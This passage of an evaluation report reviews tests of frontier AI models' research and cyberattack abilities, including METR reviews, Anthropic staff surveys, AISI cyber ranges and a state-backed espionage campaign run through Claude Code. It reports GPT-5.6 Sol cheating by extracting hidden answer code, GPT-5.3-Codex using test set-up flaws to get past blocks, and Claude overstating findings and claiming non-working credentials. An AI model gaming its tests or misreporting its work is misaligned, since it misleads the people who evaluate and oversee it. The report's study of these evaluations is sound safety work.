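The new definition also describes an end-to-end capability that nobody can safely test in full. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's September decision, which again placed the model below CB-2, depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May. Human studies can come closer to the real task than question sets do, but a study that takes weeks is hard to repeat for every model, and Anthropic released several more between May and September.

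## AI research: fast on set tasks, short of running the research

By 2026, AI models could speed up a piece of training code far more than a skilled engineer could in a working day. When researchers gave such models an open research question and most of a week to answer it, the models did all the engineering, but experts rejected the models' papers. Developers test for research ability because a model that could do AI research might improve its successors faster than people can check them.

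### Two kinds of whole task

Anthropic has described the dangerous level in more than one way. In February 2026, it asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, it asked whether the model was close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and whether AI had caused a "dramatic" acceleration of the company's work. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 specifies the acceleration as a sustained doubling in the pace of development, attributable to AI.

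In AI research, component tests are bounded engineering tasks, like those in RE-Bench. The end-to-end task can be a single research project or the work of an entire company. For a company, the evidence is a measured change in the pace of development.

A model that fails at independent projects could still speed up AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argues that progress could become much faster if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Conversely, a model that can run projects alone might add little if a shortage of computing power holds them all up.

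### From 3 times faster to 52 times faster

Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains an AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

These figures measure how fast the finished program runs, not how much sooner a research project would end. The starting code must also have been quite inefficient if a person can quadruple its speed in a day. A company's own training code presumably has less room for improvement because its engineers have already worked on it.

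The parts of a project that AI does not speed up limit the overall gain, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part 3 times faster | That part 10 times faster | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
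| 50% | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |

To double the pace, AI therefore has to speed up more than half of the work, or make half of it instant. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The 80% in the headline is Claude's share of the code Anthropic adopts. Writing code is only part of the work, so this figure does not put the company in the bottom row of the table.

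Models have made similar progress on other set tasks. On a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce research results, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones.

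Anthropic's own tests soon stopped being useful for ruling out danger. In November 2025, the company found that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, a finding quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). Three months later, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. In August 2026, it again rated the risk from automated research "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the 186-page report, finds "noticeably less conviction" in that rating because the best task-based tests had saturated.

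### Two research questions, two rejections

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was about detecting when the tabular data given to a model has changed. The agents could not look up the findings, because neither paper was public yet, and they got no hints about promising approaches.

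Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question through OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. It had five days, later extended to six, with $3,000 of model usage, credits for renting processors, its own virtual computer and full web access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Table-data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
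| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in OpenClaw itself, which the researchers fixed. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also similar to the original authors'.

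The agents made poor decisions about what to do with their results. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both tried their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them quickly and ended with weaker claims. The agent working on table data tested a few signals inside a model, found nothing useful and concluded that no such signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called "a huge leap".

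AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the faults that human reviewers later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the study. They also ignored simple instructions, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them.

The failures look more like a lack of judgement than the result of a small budget or a build-up of errors. Both agents used less than half of their model budget and fixed most of the technical errors they met, but they failed to see that their evidence did not answer the question. A set task hardly tests this judgement, because the model can see from its score whether an idea has worked. Poor tools are also a less likely explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of the questions when it ran in OpenAI's own Codex.

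Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is also noisy. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 were not borderline, and both reviewers were confident.

The standard was also very high, since the original authors had spent months on their questions. The study did not give a human researcher the same six days, so it shows that these agents could not produce a good conference paper in that time, but not that a person would have done better. More time alone would probably not have helped the agents, since they finished with hours to spare.

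It is unclear how closely the two projects resemble the work that makes AI better. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a measurable target. If most progress comes from improving measurable targets, the training-code task is closer to the real work than the two rejections suggest.

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. The company Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at a 2025 conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another company, Intology, reported that a paper by its system Zochi was accepted at the main ACL conference that year, with people helping to prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. This objection applies less to the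 AI Scientist, since its number of submissions is known, but one workshop paper is still a modest result.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would take, and the tasks are longer than those in most component tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended on how METR treated cheating. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

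| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard rule suits this threshold better because a research result copied from the answer key is worthless, whereas a shortcut can reasonably count as a success in a hacking test. The rule could still understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

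METR considered none of the three estimates robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This inference is sensible if progress is gradual, but it is not an end-to-end test of research and could miss a sudden jump in research ability. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR said this did not change its conclusions.

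### What the staff survey asked

Once its autonomy tests were saturated, Anthropic asked 16 employees mainly whether Opus 4.6 could be a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

METR found that the lowest probability participants could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result, even though a 40% chance of crossing a threshold for catastrophic risk would be alarming.

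Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it had only summaries of them. Nobody reported similar follow-ups with the participants who had given the reassuring answer. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's original risk report for counting that person as a no.

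The wording may also have encouraged low estimates. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and participants read in its opening sentence that Anthropic would use it to rule the next safety level in or out. The table with the main question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these problems minor compared with the answer options. It recommended neutral wording, more participants and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

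The survey mixes end-to-end evidence with opinion. People who use a model on real projects see it deal with vague goals and long-running work, which automated tests mostly leave out. But their answers to the main question were forecasts of what the model could do with better tools. METR doubts that people judge such things accurately, partly because of its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. An employee's account of a project that Opus 4.6 failed to finish would be stronger evidence than the same employee's estimate of its chances of finishing.

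METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of credible reports, months after release, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any relevant field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original risk report.

METR's own surveys have the same problem. In one survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR says there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Even if the estimate is accurate, it describes individual workers, whose gains could be lost while their work waits for code review or computing time.

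### Has development become faster?

The most direct evidence about the threshold is a measurement of pace. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. It also judged Opus 5.5 "far from substituting" for its research staff, though the model's research abilities were at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1. Unlike a benchmark, a measurement of pace reflects every bottleneck in the company, including untested ones.

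But this measure has limits as a safety test. A company that also hires more people and buys more chips has to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI. A sustained change also takes months to confirm, and by then the model responsible may already be in wide use. And a finding of "no doubling" could mean anything from no acceleration to just under 2 times, a difference that matters a lot for predicting when the company will reach the threshold. METR had suggested that Anthropic also track earlier signs, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on different inputs to research.

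METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks during ten business days of access before the model's release. One task was a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Tests of the model bear mainly on the first question, since the second is about what happened inside the company. Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own. METR called its evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

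Other figures from the same month suggest faster change. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the figures could be off if the models misjudged who led a piece of work.

The 26% is consistent with the finding of no doubling. If it were a share of working time and Claude did all of that work instantly, the pace would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, with everything else unchanged. Claude may also speed up work that people lead, which the index would not count, while the time people spend supervising Claude reduces the gain. The growth since February is more worrying than the 26% itself, because the same calculation would allow a doubling at a share of 50%.

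OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's priorities. These tasks are much longer than ones that take a few hours, but the system still receives them already defined, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed mostly at decisions that are already settled in a well-defined task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

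OpenAI also said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. If accurate, this is evidence that the model sped up a real project, though people remained in charge. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card does not mention it.

Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, because the companies choose the measures and what to publish about them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce and share evidence about their internal AI development, including how much automation is speeding up capability growth.

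## How soon models passed end-to-end tests that earlier models had failed

A failed end-to-end test result applies only to the model version and conditions tested. Developers release new versions every few months or sooner, so anyone relying on a failure needs some idea of how soon a newer model might pass. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where evaluators have had successive models attempt the same attacks. The first model to complete an attack usually came one or two months after the strongest model that had failed it.

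### Two simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built two cyber ranges. In the larger one, "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, including scouting, stealing credentials and reverse-engineering software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The other range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither range has active defenders.

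AISI's study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off at 100 million. An attacker could get this improvement without special skill by spending more money.

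The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. The study equates those 22 steps with about 6 of the 14 hours it then estimated an expert would need for all 32, or 43% of the work. The completed steps would therefore take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each.

On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past three.

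### The first completed attacks

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run of the 32-step attack. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 with the same limit of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview did not complete the industrial range because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

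A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack, which the earlier checkpoint had failed, in 3 of 10. The improvement came without the developer announcing a new model.

The increase from 3 to 6 completions is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The industrial result is stronger evidence, since no model had finished that range before.

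AISI's May post also reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 reports AISI's result as 1 in 10. Neither document explains the difference, which is small enough to be chance if AISI ran a second set of attempts. By either figure, GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to complete the attack, a month after GPT-5.4 had failed.

The averages also suggest that Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 because some of its runs got past the obstacle and then completed the chain. In April, its three complete runs accounted for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took across ten attempts. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. One or two hard steps in the middle of the chain would be more likely to produce this pattern than small errors spread evenly along it. AISI did not publish the end point of every run,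 so outsiders cannot confirm this.

A larger token budget might have improved Opus 4.6's results about as much as switching to Mythos Preview did. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps when its budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview averaged six steps more than that. If the log-linear trend continued, Opus 4.6 would match Mythos Preview's average with a billion tokens, which would cost about $850 at the price AISI gives for Opus 4.6. Nobody has reported trying this, and matching the average would not guarantee the same number of complete attacks. But a model's failure at 100 million tokens is weak evidence that it would also fail for attackers who can afford a billion.

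### What the step counts predicted

A pass/fail test would have given every model from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, a period of 18 months, a score of zero, whether it stopped at the second step or halfway through. But the average number of steps completed rose over that period, and in the best run a model got two thirds of the way. Anyone who saw those figures in February had reason to expect that a model would eventually complete the attack.

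The step counts were much less useful for predicting when a model would pass. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed had risen by about 0.45 a month between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6. Even at twice that pace, the six-step gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would have taken nearly seven months, but it took two.

On the industrial range, the step counts gave almost no warning that a model would soon finish the whole attack. The average in February was less than 1.5 steps out of seven, and a model completed the attack in May. Because there are only seven steps, and each may be large, a model can make a lot of progress on the next step before its score rises.

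Extrapolating from AISI's component tests would also have given a later date. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 80% of isolated cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated in February 2026, the roughly 6.2 doublings needed to reach 20-hour tasks would have taken until early 2028. This comparison exaggerates the trend's error, because AISI limited those tests to 2.5 million tokens and 80% reliability is a much higher standard than 3 successes in 10. Even so, an evaluator who used the trend to predict how long models would keep failing the range would have been badly wrong.

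Step counts also don't show why a model failed. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI noted that such a result doesn't show whether a model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or cannot sustain a long plan. The difference affects the forecast, because an attacker could supply one missing exploit much more easily than the ability to plan. Starting a run just after the difficult step would help identify the cause.

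### OpenAI's range and CyScenarioBench after GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 5 of the benchmark's 11 scenarios. Other tests showed no similar improvement. On Irregular's component tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 88% on network attacks and 73% on vulnerability research, compared with 86% and 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reported that the number of scenarios passed on its own range fell from 12 to 11.

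The test conditions may account for part of the jump. GPT-5.3-Codex had often stopped to ask for hints or given up, and Irregular tested GPT-5.4 Thinking with methods designed to maximise performance, including frequent compaction of its working memory. The same OpenAI card reports that the older GPT-5.2 Thinking solved one scenario. If it did so under comparable conditions, it passed part of a benchmark that GPT-5.3-Codex later failed entirely, and a zero for one model is a poor guide even to what closely related models can do.

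Later models solved more scenarios and solved them more reliably. The table's last column shows each model's average success rate across only the scenarios it solved, assuming all scenarios count equally.

| Model | Scenarios solved at least once | Average success rate | Average on solved scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | None | 0% | n/a |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March | 5 of 11 | 9% or 11% | 20% or 24% |
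| GPT-5.5, April | 7 of 11 | 26% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | 6 of 10 | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 9 of 10 | 59% | 66% |

OpenAI reported an average of 11% for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March and 9% in April. The benchmark also shrank from 11 scenarios to 10, so the small drop from seven solved to six is not a real decline. Results changed little between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and then the success rate doubled with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had.

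GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios on OpenAI's range in April, failing only CA/DNS Hijacking. Its new passes included EDR Evasion, the scenario with active security software. GPT-5.3-Codex had failed that scenario, which was the most important gap in OpenAI's case for treating that model as High. OpenAI attributed the improvement to GPT-5.5's persistence at exploitation, although a pass still required only one success in 16 trials. OpenAI's September card for Astra gives no range results, so it doesn't show whether Astra can complete CA/DNS Hijacking.

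These results make OpenAI's precautionary decision in February look more sensible, though they do not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was High. By April, Irregular thought GPT-5.5 might remove some bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, which is close to OpenAI's definition of High. If OpenAI had treated Irregular's zero as proof that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the capability, it would have had less than three months to build and test safeguards before a model arrived that probably needed them.

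### From ruling out Critical to declaring it

In April, OpenAI ruled out that GPT-5.5 had reached Critical, its next cyber threshold, partly on the basis of a test called VulnLMP. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human guidance, either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. In VulnLMP, the model searched browsers and other widely used, well-protected software for flaws over several days, while people supervised and redirected the work. A crash counted only as a lead; to succeed, the model had to turn a flaw into a working attack that the testing system could verify. GPT-5.5 found credible flaws in memory handling and built some pieces of an exploit, but never a complete one. OpenAI thought the model searched widely enough but judged poorly which leads deserved more work.

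On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra meets it. This was a claim about what the model can do, unlike the precautionary designation of GPT-5.3-Codex.

The main evidence was two long tests against real software, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra could use up to 64 subagents (further copies of a model working on parts of the task). After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another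 12 hours. In the other test, it took Astra less than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain higher privileges.

OpenAI therefore went from a failed attempt at a complete exploit to successful ones in about five months. The two tests differed, and outsiders can't tell how much harder or easier the new targets were, because OpenAI withheld the names of the targets Astra attacked and had retired VulnLMP. The rule against expert guidance makes Astra's success more impressive, but the 64 subagents may have given it an advantage.

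Irregular's results match the designation less closely. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of real software and devices, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in databases, phones and a browser's code engine, though Irregular had switched off the browser sandbox that normally contains attacks on the engine. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven "Elite"-tier challenges.

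OpenAI and Irregular may have tested different targets or used "hardened" differently. Even so, the threshold refers to "many", and OpenAI has published complete attacks on only two targets that it describes as hardened. Its case relies on treating those two attacks, together with the flaws found elsewhere, as a sign of a general ability. That inference is cautious, and it is reasonable because the two targets are very different kinds of software, but the published evidence does not establish that the ability is general.

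The case also mainly concerns finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's card describes no test in which Astra carried a novel attack through a defended network, so the other route to Critical remains largely untested in public. OpenAI did not need such a test because either route is enough to reach Critical.

### Months from failure to first pass

The table gives each interval twice, measured from the release of the earliest model known to have failed and from the release of the strongest model that failed before any model passed.

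| Test | Earliest failure | Strongest failure | First pass | Months from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 32-step range | GPT-4o, August 2024 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 20 and 2 |
| AISI's industrial range | Models from August 2024 on | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 21 and 1 |
| EDR Evasion on OpenAI's range | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 5 and 2 |
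| Any CyScenarioBench scenario | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 3 and 1 |
| Complete exploit against hardened software | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5 and 5 |

The CyScenarioBench row leaves out the single success credited to GPT-5.2 Thinking. The shorter intervals are more relevant to a developer deciding whether to release its strongest model, because a claim of inability would rest on that model's failure. The longer intervals partly reflect how weak the oldest models were. They also overstate how long the public knew about a failure. AISI's post about the seven-model study was at most two months old when Mythos Preview finished the range.

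These intervals come from tests by only three organisations (AISI, OpenAI and Irregular), and all fall within one period of fast progress. They are also biased towards short times, because a test that no model has passed has no interval. The Elite challenges and Irregular's fully hardened targets were still unsolved in September, and one CyScenarioBench scenario was still unsolved by Astra. Google has published no later score on the 13 attacks that Gemini 3 Pro failed.

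The unsolved tests may not all be equally hard. Irregular predicts the difficulty of its FrontierCyber challenges, but its predictions have been unreliable so far. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones. The seven failures in the Elite tier are also compatible with a model that could solve up to about a third of challenges in that tier.

Token budgets and numbers of attempts also differed between models. AISI gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview ten runs each at the full budget, but gave GPT-5.3-Codex only five and never ran GPT-4o beyond 10 million tokens. A model that finishes the range 30% of the time would fail five runs in a row about 17% of the time. Some earlier models might have finished with more attempts, although their lower step counts make this unlikely.

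Comparing different companies' models can also distort an interval, since the first pass may come from a developer that was already ahead. This makes little difference on the 32-step range, where Anthropic's models went from failing to passing in two months and OpenAI's in one.

The same speed may not apply outside cybersecurity. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial and Kirgis and colleagues' research projects each produced a failure but included no later repeat with stronger models. A cyber range is also much easier to rerun because it needs only computing time, whereas the laboratory trial took 153 people eight weeks. A failure in biology could therefore be out of date long before anyone repeats the test.

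## The reverse case: whole tasks completed despite weaker test results

In most published disagreements between component and end-to-end tests, a model does well on the component tests but badly on the end-to-end test. In the strict reverse case, a model would fail a component test for a skill that the whole task seems to require, but still complete the task under comparable conditions. In a looser version, one model does worse than another on the component tests but better on the whole task.

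Clear published examples of the strict case are very rare, partly because evaluators seldom look for them. The Frontier Model Forum's sequence of assessments lets a developer stop testing once a model fails a bottleneck skill, so nobody would learn whether the model could have completed the task another way. Evaluators also score component tests generously, so few models will fail one and then complete a longer attack that depends on the same skill.

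### Rankings that reverse

The looser version has occurred at least three times among OpenAI's models. In the table, model A did worse on the component tests but better on OpenAI's cyber range.

| Model A | Model B | Component results, A and B | Range scenarios passed, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | A behind on OpenAI's CTFs and CVE-Bench | 9 and 8 of 11 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Irregular's network attacks: 86% and 100%; vulnerability research: 72% and 80%; evasion: 53% each | 10 and 7 of 11 |
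| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5 | Irregular's medium and hard challenges: 9 and 12 of 23 | 4 and 0 of 4 |

VentureBeat reported the first pair's range scores as 81.8% and 72.7%, a difference of one scenario. The models' results differed on only three scenarios: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed two that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, and GPT-5.2-Codex passed one that the older model failed. Two to one is the most even split possible across three scenarios, so the totals are no evidence that the older model was better at whole attacks. The four scenarios that OpenAI added later don't distinguish the models, because both failed all of them.

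The specific scenarios the newer model failed provide slightly better evidence. According to OpenAI, the closely related GPT-5.2 Thinking failed the same two, so the two GPT-5.2 models had no successes in a combined 32 trials on each. If all three models had the same chance of success per trial, this pattern would occur at most about 15% of the time on any one scenario. Seeing it twice suggests that the GPT-5.2 models were worse at something those attacks require, although with 11 scenarios there were more opportunities for the pattern to arise by chance.

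The second reversal depends on comparing results from different testers. OpenAI reports that Irregular also ran the two models in different agent programs. An earlier change of agent program coincided with an 11-point change in GPT-5.2-Codex's network score, nearly as large as the 14-point gap between these two models.

The reversal disappears when we read each tester's results separately. On OpenAI's CTFs, GPT-5.3-Codex tied with the best earlier model, so it was at least level with GPT-5.2 Thinking there, and it did better on the range. On Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex on every type of component and solved one multi-stage scenario, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved none.

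The third pair has the widest gap on the range and the most plausible mechanism. Compaction, a form of memory management, helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the range, and Irregular did not make full use of it. Compaction should help little with a short puzzle and a lot with a long attack, so it could produce a real reversal. But OpenAI also credits it with part of the later gains on CTFs, so its benefits are not limited to whole tasks.

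### Success by an unintended route

GPT-5.3-Codex came closest to the strict reverse case on EDR Evasion, the range scenario with active security software. In its first attempts, the model set off so many alerts that the test blocked it from finishing, so it had failed at the skill the scenario was built to measure. It then completed the task by using a mistake in OpenAI's test set-up to get past the block.

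Something similar happened on HTTPS Oracle, where the model is supposed to find a weakness in encrypted traffic. Instead, it used a mistake in the set-up to get the information it needed.

OpenAI fixed both mistakes and tested the model again. On HTTPS Oracle, the model found the intended weakness, so it had the skill to pass without the shortcut. On EDR Evasion, it kept trying similar shortcuts without success, and OpenAI recorded a failure. If OpenAI had counted the first success on EDR Evasion, the model would have passed 13 of the 15 scenarios instead of 12.

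OpenAI calls both shortcuts "realistic but unintended tradecraft", and there is a good case for counting them as capability, because real networks contain unplanned mistakes and attackers can use any that work. However, a success that depends on one accidental flaw is weak evidence that the model would succeed on a network without it. How to judge GPT-5.3-Codex's performance on EDR Evasion also depends on what the test is meant to measure. The model failed to avoid detection both times, but it still reached its goal once after being noticed, on a network with a particular fault.

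Retesting is more informative than any rule for scoring shortcuts. Gemini 3 Pro took two shortcuts, and GPT-5.2-Codex found an unintended solution in December, so it was unclear whether the models could also have succeeded as intended. OpenAI's retests in February resolved this for both scenarios.

Repairs also change what a range measures. Ordinary networks contain clutter that OpenAI's range lacks, which can distract a model but can also include forgotten accounts and careless settings that let an attacker in. Each time OpenAI closes an accidental route, the range becomes a purer test of the intended route, and failing it becomes weaker evidence that a model would fail on ordinary networks, where such routes remain open.

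### An espionage campaign that relied on Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real operation. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

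Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

The percentage leaves out the largest human contribution, which was building the framework that passed tasks to Claude and connected it to hacking tools. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team: "The hardest part of this entire system was building this framework." Klein thought the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Anthropic also does not explain whether its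 percentage refers to hours, steps or requests, which could give very different figures for a model that works much faster than a person.

The framework did much of what models fail to do in end-to-end tests. It split each attack into small tasks, tracked progress and managed the move from one phase to the next. Irregular found that GPT-5.2-Codex could not reliably link steps in this way "without human guidance". GPT-5.2-Codex is another company's model, but GTG-1002's framework and operators supplied the skill it lacked. In its report, Anthropic also credits Claude itself with keeping track of attacks over several days, so it is unclear how much of this work the framework did.

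The operators also caught Claude's mistakes. It often overstated its findings, claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. An error like this can ruin the whole run in a test without a human partner, but the campaign's operators could notice it and have the model try again.

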